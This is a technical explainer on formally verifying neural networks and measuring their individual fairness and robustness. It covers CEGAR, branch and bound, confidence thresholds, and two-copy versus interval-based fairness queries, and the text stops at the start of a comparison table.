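# Measuring neural-network fairness and robustness with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and why it scales poorly

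## Neural-network verification and the original abstraction-refinement loop

Neural-network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses logic and mathematics to establish what software can and cannot do. A verifier takes a trained network and a statement about its behaviour, and tries either to prove that the statement holds for every input in some set, including untested inputs, or to refute it. Usually the statement is a safety requirement and the result is a yes or a no.

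A smaller family of methods uses the same techniques to measure what proportion of a network's possible inputs a problem affects. Consider a network that approves or refuses loans based on an applicant's income, debt, age and gender. A verifier can check whether any possible applicant would get a different decision if only the recorded gender changed, but a yes doesn't show whether this affects a tiny fraction of possible applicants or half of them. To measure the proportion, the methods divide the set of possible inputs into regions, prove what they can about each region, and add up the proven ones. They do this by combining a way of bounding a network's output over a region with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a loop that comes from hardware design.

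### Classifiers made of ReLU units

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the total. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a total $c$ into $\max(0, c)$. The unit is called active when $c$ is positive and inactive when $c$ is negative. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, the decision depends only on the difference between the scores, so a loan is approved if the difference is above zero and denied if it is below zero.

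Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU units:

$$a = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\ -x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = -a - b$$

For the input (1, 0.5) the first unit gives 1.5, the second gives 0, and the output $y$ is −1.5.

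If we fix in advance which units are active, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But $N$ units allow up to $2^N$ patterns of active and inactive, too many to check one by one (*Learning to Split*, 2025). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Particular cases can still be manageable. *Reluplex* also verified properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, proving, for instance, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which allows up to about $10^{90}$ patterns, but many of the units turned out not to matter to the search.

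### The verification question and its three answers

A verification question has a network $f$, a region of inputs $C$ and a property $P$ of the output. It asks whether

$$x \in C \implies P(f(x))$$

holds for every $x$. Bunel and colleagues rewrite every such question in one standard form: add a few layers to the end of the network so that the property holds exactly when the output is positive, then ask whether the minimum output over the region is above zero. Their example property is $y > -5$ on the whole square of inputs. Adding 5 to the output puts it in standard form.

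A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property), or neither, because it ran out of time or its analysis was too coarse. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct counterexample, and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a counterexample has to substantiate it, since anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

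Rounding complicates even that check, because verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks with rounded ones. Earlier competitions let a counterexample miss the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to the same property could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the region. If the output satisfies its constraints only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

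A verification method is sound if its proofs are never wrong. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as the minimum for any formal method. A method is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, use this sense when they list the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks. Bunel and colleagues use the terms differently, applying "unsound" to methods that can only find counterexamples and "incomplete" to methods that can only find proofs. Many useful methods are sound but incomplete. They often return "unknown", but when they return "proved", the property holds.

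### Over-approximating one neuron

Sound methods get their speed by replacing the network with a simpler abstraction that includes all of the network's behaviours and possibly others. This is called over-approximation. If the abstraction never violates the property, the network can't either.

For a single ReLU unit the abstraction is a triangle. Suppose the total $c$ entering the unit lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, with zero somewhere in between, and call the unit's output $d$. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the bent ReLU curve with three straight constraints:

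$$d \ge 0, \qquad d \ge c, \qquad d \le \frac{u\,(c - l)}{u - l}$$

If $l = -2$ and $u = 6$, the last constraint becomes $d \le 0.75(c + 2)$. At $c = 0$ the real unit outputs 0, but the constraints allow anything up to 1.5. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a unit "unstable" if its interval crosses zero. The area between the straight lines and the true curve is the unit's relaxation error.

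Splitting the interval shrinks the triangle. If [−2, 6] is cut at its midpoint, the unit is always active on the right half, so the abstraction there is exact. The left half still crosses zero, but with a smaller error, and cutting it at its midpoint, 0, removes that error.

| Interval for $c$ | Upper constraint | Error at $c = 0$ | Area of the triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−2, 6] | $d \le 0.75(c+2)$ | 1.5 | 6 |
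| [2, 6] | $d = c$, exact | not in the interval | 0 |
| [−2, 2] | $d \le 0.5(c+2)$ | 1 | 2 |
| [−2, 0] | $d = 0$, exact | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 2] | $d = c$, exact | 0 | 0 |

Relaxing one unit adds little error, but relaxing many units separately can add much more, because the abstraction can then combine values that no single input produces. The two-unit network above shows this with an even cruder abstraction, interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each unit. Over the whole square, $x_1 + x_2$ runs from −4 to 4, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 4, and the computed lower bound on $y$ is −8. That bound is too low to prove $y > -5$. But an output of −8 requires $a = b = 4$, so $x_1 + x_2$ would have to equal both 4 and −4. The violation is therefore spurious, meaning that no input to the real network produces it.

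Halving the square along $x_1$ improves the bound to −6 on each half, which still isn't enough. Halving each piece along $x_2$ gives four smaller squares, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of −4 on each. This proves the property for the whole square, but it takes seven bound computations (one for the square, two for the halves, four for the quarters). Ehlers's triangles prove it with one. They limit $a$ to $(x_1 + x_2 + 4)/2$ and $b$ to $(4 - x_1 - x_2)/2$. The two limits add up to 4, so $y \ge -4$ follows without splitting. Verifiers constantly make this trade-off, since tighter bounds take more computation per region but leave fewer regions to examine.

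### Branch and bound

The procedure just followed by hand is called branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of it. For a question in standard form, it keeps a list of unsettled pieces of the problem. It takes a piece off the list, splits it, and computes a lower bound on the network's output over each part. If the bound is above zero, that part can't contain a counterexample and the procedure drops it. It also looks for an input with a negative output, and stops if it finds one. Any part that hasn't been ruled out or shown to contain a counterexample goes back on the list.

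Two common ways to split a problem are to halve the interval of an input and to treat the active and inactive cases of an unstable ReLU unit separately. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, and ReLU splitting better suited to image networks, which have far too many inputs to halve in turn. Input splitting has a further advantage when measuring a share of the input domain, because the volume of a box is just the product of its side lengths, whereas the set of inputs that activates a unit deep in the network can have a complicated shape whose volume is hard to compute.

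Branch and bound is still the standard approach. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls it the state-of-the-art remedy for spurious counterexamples in ordinary robustness verification. α,β-CROWN, which came first among the thirteen tools Ladner and colleagues ranked, combines branch and bound with fast propagation of linear bounds on GPUs.

### The original CEGAR loop

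Refining an abstraction only where it misleads is an older idea than any of this. It comes from model checking, a technique from the 1980s that explores every state a finite system can reach. The states of a chip multiply as components run in parallel, and the count soon outgrows any computer. Engineers coped by writing simplified models by hand, which took skill and a lot of time. In 2000 Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the work with a loop:

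1. Build an abstraction by lumping the system's states into groups. One group can move to another if any state in the first can move to any state in the second.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it holds for the real system, and the loop ends with a proof.
3. Otherwise the model checker produces a counterexample, a path through the groups. Test whether the real system can follow that path. If it can, report the path and stop.
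4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Split one of the groups so that the false path disappears, and go back to step 2.

Their smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property is that the light always turns red again eventually. The abstraction keeps red and lumps green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because green can move to yellow, and both now belong to "go", the abstract light can move from "go" to "go". The model checker therefore finds a run that starts at red and then stays in "go" forever. The real light can't do this, since yellow leads only to red. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the false run, and the property holds. (Here the refinement has simply restored the original system. The loop pays off when it can stop well before that.)

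A second example, with twelve states in four groups of three, shows how the counterexample determines which group to split. The abstract path visits the four groups in order. In the real system, the only state it can reach in the third group is state 9, which has no step into the fourth. State 7, also in the third group, has such a step, but no step leads to it. The false path exists only because 7 and 9 share a group, so the refinement separates them. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement of this kind is NP-hard, and used a fast heuristic that finds a good enough one.

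The loop is complete for the properties they covered, because every group contains at least one state and the splitting must eventually stop. But a region of real-valued inputs, such as an interval of incomes, can be halved forever. Refinement also sometimes fails to terminate on software, as Urban and Miné note, though Microsoft has used CEGAR successfully to check Windows device drivers.

The first industrial trial was on a Fujitsu multimedia chip design with about 500 registers. Two existing model checkers failed on it, but the new loop abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a previously unnoticed bug. The idea had a precursor in Robert Kurshan's localization reduction, which starts from a few relevant components and adds more whenever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. In 2015, CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification, gave its award to eight people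 for the two techniques together. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues stress in a longer 2003 account, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, that an over-approximation can raise a false alarm but can't produce a false proof.

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* applied counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to neural networks that, according to Ehlers, had 6 nodes. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) works with a later version that merges neurons to get a smaller network. As in the method from 2000, the verifier runs the original network on the counterexample, returns the counterexample if it is real, and refines the abstraction if it isn't.

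In all these versions, the loop stops at the first real counterexample. That suits a chip designer, who fixes the bug and runs the check again, and doesn't need to know what percentage of the chip's behaviour the bug affects. For the loan network, the goal is to measure that kind of percentage, so the loop has to record the counterexample and continue through the rest of the domain. Each counterexample is a single pair of applicants. It proves that the region around it isn't fair throughout, but the unfair part could be nearly all of that region or almost none of it.

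## Choosing the fairness or robustness score to compute

A fairness score is the share of inputs that a network treats fairly, so it depends on the definition of fair treatment for a single input and on the set of inputs considered. Changing either can change the score a great deal, even when the network stays the same.

### Individual fairness and the fairness score

Write an input as $x = (s, z)$, where $s$ is the protected attribute, such as gender, and $z$ is everything else about the applicant. A classifier $f$ treats that input fairly if changing $s$ alone never changes the predicted class:

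$$f(s, z) = f(s', z) \quad \text{for every possible value } s'$$

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calls a network individually fair on a domain $X$ if, for every $x$ in $X$, changing only the protected attribute doesn't change the decision. It doesn't matter whether the decision is good or bad for the applicant, so refusing a woman counts as fair if the network would also refuse a man with an otherwise identical file.

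The yes-or-no definition becomes a score once somebody counts. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGemini*, call an input that fails the test a discriminatory sample, and define the fairness score as the share of inputs that pass:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\{(s,z) \in X : f(s,z) = f(s',z) \text{ for every } s'\}|}{|X|}$$

If a network has 1,000 possible inputs and changing the protected attribute does not affect the prediction for 800 of them, the score is 80%. The score uses the number of inputs when the attributes are whole numbers and their volume when the attributes are real numbers.

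The names vary between papers. Xie and colleagues use "dependency fairness" for what Kim and colleagues call "individual fairness". The FairNNV papers, discussed below, call it "counterfactual fairness" and use "individual fairness" for a version that also lets the other attributes change slightly.

### Global robustness, and why some inputs always fail

Robustness asks about small changes to any attribute. A network is locally robust at one input if no input within a distance $\epsilon$ gets a different class. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define global robustness by demanding this everywhere:

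$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \implies f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X$$

Almost no useful network satisfies this requirement. For example, if a network approves loans for incomes above 50 thousand, an applicant on 50.1 thousand gets the loan and an applicant on 49.9 thousand doesn't. Reducing the tolerance doesn't help, because some pairs of applicants on either side of the threshold will still be within it. The same problem arises whenever the decision depends on a continuous attribute, so the only networks that pass are those that give everybody the same answer.

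Tolerance causes the same problem for fairness. A man and a woman whose incomes differ by a few pounds seem similar enough to compare, so the fairness condition is extended to every pair that differs in gender and lies within $\epsilon$ in the other attributes. The income rule above fails this condition even though it ignores gender, because a woman on 50.1 and a man on 49.9 get different decisions.

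Robustness is more informative as a share of the input domain. With incomes from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 1, only the inputs between 49 and 51 fail, so the network is robust on 98% of the domain. The failing band widens as more attributes are allowed to move. For a linear rule that compares $\sum w_i x_i$ with a cut-off $t$, an input away from the edges of the domain fails when $|\sum w_i x_i - t|$ is at most about $\sum |w_i|\epsilon_i$. Each attribute with a tolerance adds a term to that bound.

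### The confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues deal with the boundary by ignoring inputs about which the network is unsure. Classifiers usually turn their final scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With two classes it is

$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|d|}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 on the boundary and rises towards 1 away from it. (An earlier fix, by Leino and colleagues, gave the classifier an extra "no decision" class for inputs where the top two probabilities are close.)

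Their combined definition has a tolerance $\epsilon_i$ for each attribute and a confidence threshold $\kappa$. A network is $\epsilon$-$\kappa$-robust if, for all $x$ and $x'$ in the domain,

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every } i \ \text{ and } \ \text{conf}(x) > \kappa \implies f(x) = f(x')$$

For $\epsilon$-$\kappa$-fairness, the tolerances apply only to the unprotected attributes, and the protected attribute must differ. Published definitions vary when there are several protected attributes. Athavale and colleagues require all of them to differ, so if gender and race are both protected, their formula excludes pairs of people who differ in gender alone. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, require at least one to differ, which includes those pairs.

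Zhao and colleagues also turned the two properties into scores. (Their own tool handles tree ensembles, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees, but the definitions suit any classifier that reports a confidence.) Both scores have the form

$$\frac{|\{x : \text{conf}(x) > \kappa \text{ and no permitted change alters } f(x)\}|}{|\{x : \text{conf}(x) > \kappa\}|}$$

With $\kappa = 0$ and no tolerance, the fairness version is the original fairness score. Otherwise the threshold removes inputs from the bottom of the fraction as well as the top. Suppose the loan network's score difference is $d = 0.5 \times (\text{income} - 50)$, and the tolerance is again 1:

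| $\kappa$ | Share of the domain that counts | Robust share of those inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.75 | 95.6% | 100% |

From a threshold of about 0.62 upwards, the network is globally robust. Nothing about its decisions has changed between the rows.

That makes the score sensitive to the scale of a network's confidence values. Multiplying all the network's output scores by ten leaves every decision the same but raises the threshold needed for a proof from 0.62 to 0.99. Dividing them by a hundred leaves no input with a confidence of 0.75, so at that threshold the yes-or-no property holds because there is nothing to check. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this second case, but answer that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that making confidence match accuracy is a separate field of research. Even so, two networks'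 scores at the same $\kappa$ are comparable only if their confidences mean roughly the same thing.

The experiments used four small networks that gave yes-or-no answers and had up to 50 neurons each. One, trained on the German Credit data (1,000 people whom a bank classed as good or bad risks), had robustness counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. A binary search found that 0.75 was the lowest threshold at which its robustness could be proved. A network trained on COMPAS data to predict whether defendants will reoffend did much worse on fairness. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, the verifier found a counterexample in which the network's confidence was 0.969, and could prove fairness only above 0.999. With gender as the protected attribute, it found counterexamples at every threshold.

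They also report that their Adult and Law School networks are robust at every confidence above 0.5, which may be less reassuring than it sounds. These networks have two classes, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only inputs exactly on the decision boundary. If the inputs vary continuously, a proof at 0.5 means that the domain contains no decision boundary, so the network gives everyone the same answer.

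According to Zhao and colleagues, no tool computed the confidence-based scores for neural networks when they wrote. DeepGemini and FairQuant, the two main tools for measuring fairness in neural networks, have no confidence threshold.

### Which inputs form the domain

Tools usually define the domain as a box, with a minimum and maximum value for each attribute. The box contains every combination of values, including many that match no real person. The German Credit data covers 1,000 people, but for one network trained on it, Kim and colleagues put the number of possible individuals at over 435 trillion.

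The edges of the box directly affect the score. Suppose a network approves men with incomes above 45 and women with incomes above 55. It treats everyone between 45 and 55 unfairly. If the box covers incomes from 0 to 100, the network's fairness score is 90%. Extending the box to 1,000 to include a few very rich applicants raises the score to 99%. A score therefore means little without its input ranges, and comparing two networks requires using the same box for both.

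Narrowing the domain to the applicants who matter helps. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022), a verifier for individual fairness, supports targeted queries for purposes like this. The narrowest choice is the training data, which is easy to score by running the network on each record, but Xie and colleagues warn that the result differs from the score over the whole domain.

### Weighting inputs equally or by population

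Kim and colleagues compute their percentages by dividing one volume by another, which treats every point in the box as equally likely. A 17-year-old with a doctorate who works 90 hours a week therefore counts as much as a 40-year-old office worker.

The alternative is to draw the applicant from a probability distribution $p$ that describes the population:

$$\text{score}_p = \Pr_{(s,z) \sim p}\left[f(s,z) = f(s',z) \text{ for every } s'\right]$$

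If 30% of real applicants have incomes between 45 and 55, the network with the two cut-offs scores 70% on this measure, compared with 90% or 99% under equal weights. Extending the box to include very rich applicants now barely raises the score, because few applicants have such incomes. The box can also be infinite, which is impossible with equal weights.

Kim and colleagues say that their method extends easily to non-uniform populations. In principle it does, by adding up each region's probability instead of its share of the volume. If the attributes are independent, that probability is a product of one factor per attribute. Real attributes aren't independent (age and education are correlated), so each region's probability takes more work to compute. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, used a Bayesian network, which builds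 a joint distribution out of conditional probabilities, and fitted it to US census data with up to eight attributes.

A proof about a weighted score holds only for the modelled population. If the population model gives too little probability to a small group, unfairness towards that group barely affects the score. Equal weighting describes the actual applicants poorly, but it does not discount rare applicants in this way, so it can be the better choice for finding defects in the network.

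### Scoring the whole domain or a set of test samples

Both versions so far cover every input in the domain. A cheaper approach takes a set of real people and checks them one at a time. Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *FairNNV*, define a Verified Fairness score over $n$ samples:

$$\text{VF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the tool certifies sample $i$ as fair and 0 otherwise. They used 100 randomly chosen samples for each network. FairNNV is now part of a general verification toolbox, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested on two networks for the Adult Census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The small network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single layer of 50. In the first column of results, only the sensitive attribute changes. In the others,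 the remaining numerical attributes may also move by up to $\epsilon$.

| | $\epsilon = 0$ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small: certified | 89% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 22% |
| Small: seconds per sample | 0.78 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 3.41 | 5.53 |
| Medium: certified | 87% | 82% | 71% | 50% | 27% |
| Medium: seconds per sample | 0.72 | 10.10 | 21.75 | 39.73 | 98.70 |

The figures of 89% and 87% require little verification, because flipping a two-valued attribute and changing nothing else gives exactly one new input per person, and running the network twice would settle each case. Both scores come from a sample, so they have a sampling error. For 100 people and a score near 89%, that error is about six percentage points either way, which is too large to rank the two networks.

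Formal verification becomes worthwhile once $\epsilon$ is above zero, because each sample then has a continuous region around it that testing cannot exhaust. But these scores have no confidence threshold, so the boundary problem returns. The small network's score falls from 89% to 22% partly because some decisions depend on gender and partly because some people are near the decision boundary. Running the same tolerances with gender held fixed would help separate these two effects.

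Whole-domain results for similar networks look quite different. Kim and colleagues analysed twelve Adult networks, also with gender protected, and certified between 19% and 91% of the domain as fair. For one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, like the medium network above, they certified 33.29% and left nearly all the rest undecided. For two with 24 neurons in two layers, like the small network, they certified 90.68% and 58.82%. These networks may not have the same weights as the ones above, so the differences may not come from the scoring method alone. But 87% and 33% would be compatible even for a single network, because the first is a share of sampled people and the second is a proven minimum for the whole input domain, where most points don't correspond to real people.

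Certifying sampled inputs, even with a tolerance around each one, covers very little of the input domain. If each of 13 attributes could move by a tenth of its range in either direction, the region around one person would be $0.2^{13}$ of the domain, less than a billionth.

### The objection that withholding the attribute is enough

Boetius and colleagues reject individual fairness as a sufficient standard. If a network never receives the protected attribute, changing the attribute can't change its output, so the network automatically scores 100%. But they argue that withholding the attribute doesn't make decisions fair and can even do harm. The usual reason, given by Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2023), is that a network can infer the attribute from other inputs, such as zip codes.

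The score can distinguish between networks that receive the attribute. All 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested take age, gender or race as an input, and their certified shares range from 19% to nearly 100%. These are research networks trained on public datasets, though, so they don't show how common the practice is among lenders or employers. The score is also useful for comparing networks only while nobody is trying to raise it. Boetius and colleagues point out that the attribute can be set to a fixed value wherever fairness is required. An operator could enter every applicant as male and reach 100% without retraining the network. Each woman would then get the decision that the network gives a man with the same file, but any disadvantage that came through her zip code would remain.

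With a large enough tolerance $\epsilon$ on income, a network that never sees gender no longer passes automatically, but its score still doesn't reflect whether income stands in for gender. If women in some population earn less than equally reliable men, the verifier may now compare a woman earning 45 with a man earning 52, and the network can fail. However, the network treats two men earning 45 and 52 just as differently. Its score would be the same in a population where income had nothing to do with gender, because the tolerance doesn't specify which attributes stand in for gender, or in which direction.

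It also does nothing about zip codes if they are a categorical input. Athavale and colleagues set the distance between two different categories to 1 and the tolerance to 0.5, so only people with the same zip code are compared. Raising the tolerance to 1 would allow comparisons between any two zip codes, in effect making zip code a protected attribute too. This answers the objection for this one proxy, provided the developer has identified it and accepts that every legitimate use of location will lower the score.

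The objection holds against anyone who treats a high score as proof of a fair decision process. The score measures only how often the recorded attribute itself can change the outcome. A low score still indicates a real defect in a network that uses the attribute.

### Group measures such as demographic parity

Boetius and colleagues verify demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups:

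$$\frac{\Pr[f(x) = \text{yes} \mid x \text{ is disadvantaged}]}{\Pr[f(x) = \text{yes} \mid x \text{ is advantaged}]} \ge \gamma$$

A common choice for $\gamma$ is 0.8. A model can fail this test even if it isn't given gender. For example, if 50% of men and 30% of women earn more than 50, the income rule has a ratio of 0.6 and fails, although its fairness score is 100%.

Xie and colleagues describe dependency fairness as a stronger notion than group fairness, because it applies to every individual. The previous example shows that it isn't logically stronger, since a network can satisfy it and still fail demographic parity. A network can also satisfy demographic parity and fail dependency fairness. Suppose men and women have the same spread of incomes, and a network approves men above the median and women below it. It approves half of each group, so its demographic parity ratio is 1, but nearly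 every applicant would get the opposite decision if the recorded gender changed, so its fairness score is about zero.

The two kinds of measure can also diverge in practice. Tumlin and colleagues (2024) retrained three Adult networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and the first model learns to prevent this. The ratio of approval rates improved by 0.05 to 0.15 for all three networks, and two other group measures, based on error rates, also improved. However, the debiased networks generally had lower Verified Fairness scores than the originals. Tumlin and colleagues hypothesize that debiasing works on people like those in the data but carries over badly to unusual inputs nearby.

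Demographic parity needs a population model from the start, because an approval rate is a rate among some set of people. It also lacks the kind of counterexample that individual fairness has, a single man and woman who get different decisions, because no pair of applicants can violate a statement about two rates. VeriVITAL's tool documentation, *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, lists demographic parity among the properties the tool can't yet verify. Boetius and colleagues handle it by computing bounds on each group's approval probability and combining them into bounds on the ratio of the two.

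## Posing a comparison of two individuals as a verification query

Individual fairness compares two applicants, but a standard verification question is about one input at a time. To use a solver, we have to rewrite the comparison as a question about one network and one region of inputs. DeepGemini and FairQuant do this differently, which affects the regions each tool can resolve and how much computing each answer requires.

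### Why an ordinary robustness query fails

A robustness verifier starts from one known input and tries to prove that every input within a small distance of it gets the same label. A fairness measurement has no such starting point, because it covers every applicant in the domain. Enlarging the distance until the region around one applicant includes the whole domain would require the verifier to prove that everybody gets the same decision. Even a rule that uses only income would fail this test, and, as Kim and colleagues point out, a network that passed it would be practically useless.

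The problem comes from the query, and the same solver can do better with a different one. Kim and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN a merged network containing two copies of the original, one for each protected group, and it found counterexamples in seconds. They objected that it then stopped without giving a percentage, but any single query over the whole domain has that limit. DeepGemini runs the same query on one region at a time.

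### The two-copy query and its theorem

Xie and colleagues join the network $N$ to an identical copy $N'$. The two networks share the unprotected inputs, but each has its own protected inputs. In their illustration, a credit network takes age and race, with race protected, so the combined network takes age, race and race′, and returns both networks' outputs. In general, a network with $n$ inputs, $k$ of them protected, and $m$ classes becomes one with $n + k$ inputs and $2m$ outputs.

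Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the class scores from $N$ and $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$ the scores from $N'$. Write $\text{pred}_i$ for the statement that class $i$ wins in $N$, meaning $y_i > y_j$ for every other class $j$, and $\text{pred}'_i$ for the same statement about $N'$. The theorem is that $N$ is individually fair if and only if every input to the combined network satisfies

$$\bigvee_i \left(\text{pred}_i \wedge \text{pred}'_i\right)$$

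The formula means that some class wins in both copies. The proof is almost immediate, since an input to the combined network is a pair of people who differ at most in the protected attributes. The theorem is useful because the formula is an ordinary output property of an ordinary network, so any complete verifier can decide it, for the whole domain or for one region.

For the loan network, let $d$ be the "approve" score minus the "refuse" score in one copy and $d'$ the same difference in the other. The solver looks for an income, debt and age in the region that give $d > 0$ and $d' < 0$, with gender set to 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second. A second search reverses the signs. Fixing the genders prevents a solver that treats gender as a continuous number from returning somebody whose gender is 0.4. If the attribute has five values and the solver can't handle whole-number variables, there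 are ten pairs of values to check.

The theorem's strict inequalities fail on the decision boundary, where the top scores are equal. No class wins in either copy there, so the formula is false even though the copies agree. Read literally, it would classify nearly every network with continuous inputs as unfair, including networks that ignore gender. A practical query needs a rule for ties, such as counting them as refusals, which changes the search to $d > 0$ and $d' \le 0$. Solvers built on linear programming can't express $d > 0$ exactly, so they need a small margin, such as $d \ge 10^{-6}$, and pairs inside the margin go unchecked.

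Xie and colleagues designed the reduction to work with existing engines, such as Reluplex and Neurify. According to Kim and colleagues, DeepGemini runs on Marabou, an exact solver developed from Reluplex that can split unstable ReLU units into their two cases.

### FairQuant's interval test

Given a region, FairQuant computes lower and upper bounds on the original network's output twice, once with the protected attribute fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, without building a combined network. It computes the bounds by symbolic interval analysis, which carries each unit's bounds through the network as linear expressions in the inputs and converts them to numbers at the end.

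Suppose 0 stands for women and 1 for men, and an output above zero means approval. FairQuant compares the two intervals as follows:

| Women's outputs | Men's outputs | Verdict on the region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lower bound above 0 | lower bound above 0 | fair: everyone is approved |
| upper bound below 0 | upper bound below 0 | fair: everyone is refused |
| lower bound above 0 | upper bound below 0 | unfair: women approved, men refused |
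| upper bound below 0 | lower bound above 0 | unfair: women refused, men approved |
| anything else | anything else | undecided |

The first four verdicts are sound because the true outputs lie inside the computed intervals. Both "unfair" verdicts apply to every pair in the region, whereas a single counterexample establishes unfairness for only one pair. With three protected groups, FairQuant computes three intervals and checks that each group gets one label throughout the region and that the labels match. The number of bound computations therefore grows with the number of groups, not the number of pairs.

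Both "fair" rows require everybody in the region to get the same decision. This requirement made the robustness query hopeless, and it works in FairQuant only because FairQuant applies it to small regions. A robustness verifier inside a similar splitting loop could certify many of the same regions. But FairQuant can also prove a region unfair throughout, and it bounds each group separately instead of including impossible values of the protected attribute between 0 and 1.

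### What separate intervals lose

A network that ignores gender and computes $d = \text{income} - 45$, for incomes from 0 to 100, has a true fairness score of 100%. FairQuant's interval is [−45, 55] for both women and men. These bounds are exact, but the verdict is still "undecided" because two separate intervals don't show which woman corresponds to which man. The test therefore has to allow for a woman scoring 55 while her male counterpart scores −45.

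Repeatedly halving the unproven part of the range certifies 93.75% of the domain after nine interval tests. The first split proves 50 to 100 fair, because everyone there is approved. Later splits prove 0 to 25 fair, then 25 to 37.5, then 37.5 to 43.75. The remaining piece runs from 43.75 to 50, and however often it is halved, some piece will still contain 45.

A single two-copy query gives an answer for the whole domain. Both copies receive the same income, so $d = d'$, and no applicant can have $d > 0$ and $d' \le 0$.

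That one query may still take a long time if the network has hidden units. The earlier example of the triangle abstraction used a ReLU unit whose total ranges over [−2, 6]. In a network that ignores gender, the two copies of this unit always receive the same total and give the same output. But if a solver relaxes each copy separately, a total of 0 allows one copy to output 0 and the other 1.5. To rule this out, the solver has to split the unit into its active and inactive cases or track the difference between the copies directly. An exact solver will eventually answer the query, but it may have to examine a great many combinations of cases.

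FairQuant could recover some of this precision with little extra computation. Before the final step, it has both outputs as linear expressions in the same income, debt and age, so a small linear program could test whether one output can be positive while the other is negative. Converting the expressions to numbers first loses the information that both outputs depend on the same inputs.

The exact query also helps in fewer cases than the example suggests. Training rarely gives gender a weight of exactly zero, so a network that receives gender usually has slightly different decision boundaries for men and women. With continuous inputs, every region that contains applicants between the two boundaries contains a counterexample. The exact solver returns one, but the region still needs to be split.

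The interval test can do better in such places. For example, the earlier network approves men above 45 and women above 55. On the region from 46 to 54, the interval test proves that the network approves every man and refuses every woman, so the whole region counts as unfair. DeepGemini's query on the same region returns a single pair. Exactness is therefore most useful where the protected attribute makes no difference, or where the attributes are whole numbers and no possible applicant falls in the gap.

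### The cost of exact answers

A second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLU units, which squares the number of activation patterns in the worst case. For a network with 50 ReLU units, the number of patterns rises from about $10^{15}$ to about $10^{30}$.

Kim and colleagues didn't run DeepGemini. They compared FairQuant with Fairify, which also gives an exact description of the network to a solver, and argued that DeepGemini shares its limitations because Marabou belongs to the same family of solvers. They add that DeepGemini's own tests stopped at around 250 hidden neurons. Fairify and FairQuant each had 30 minutes per network, and these four results show the range:

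| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
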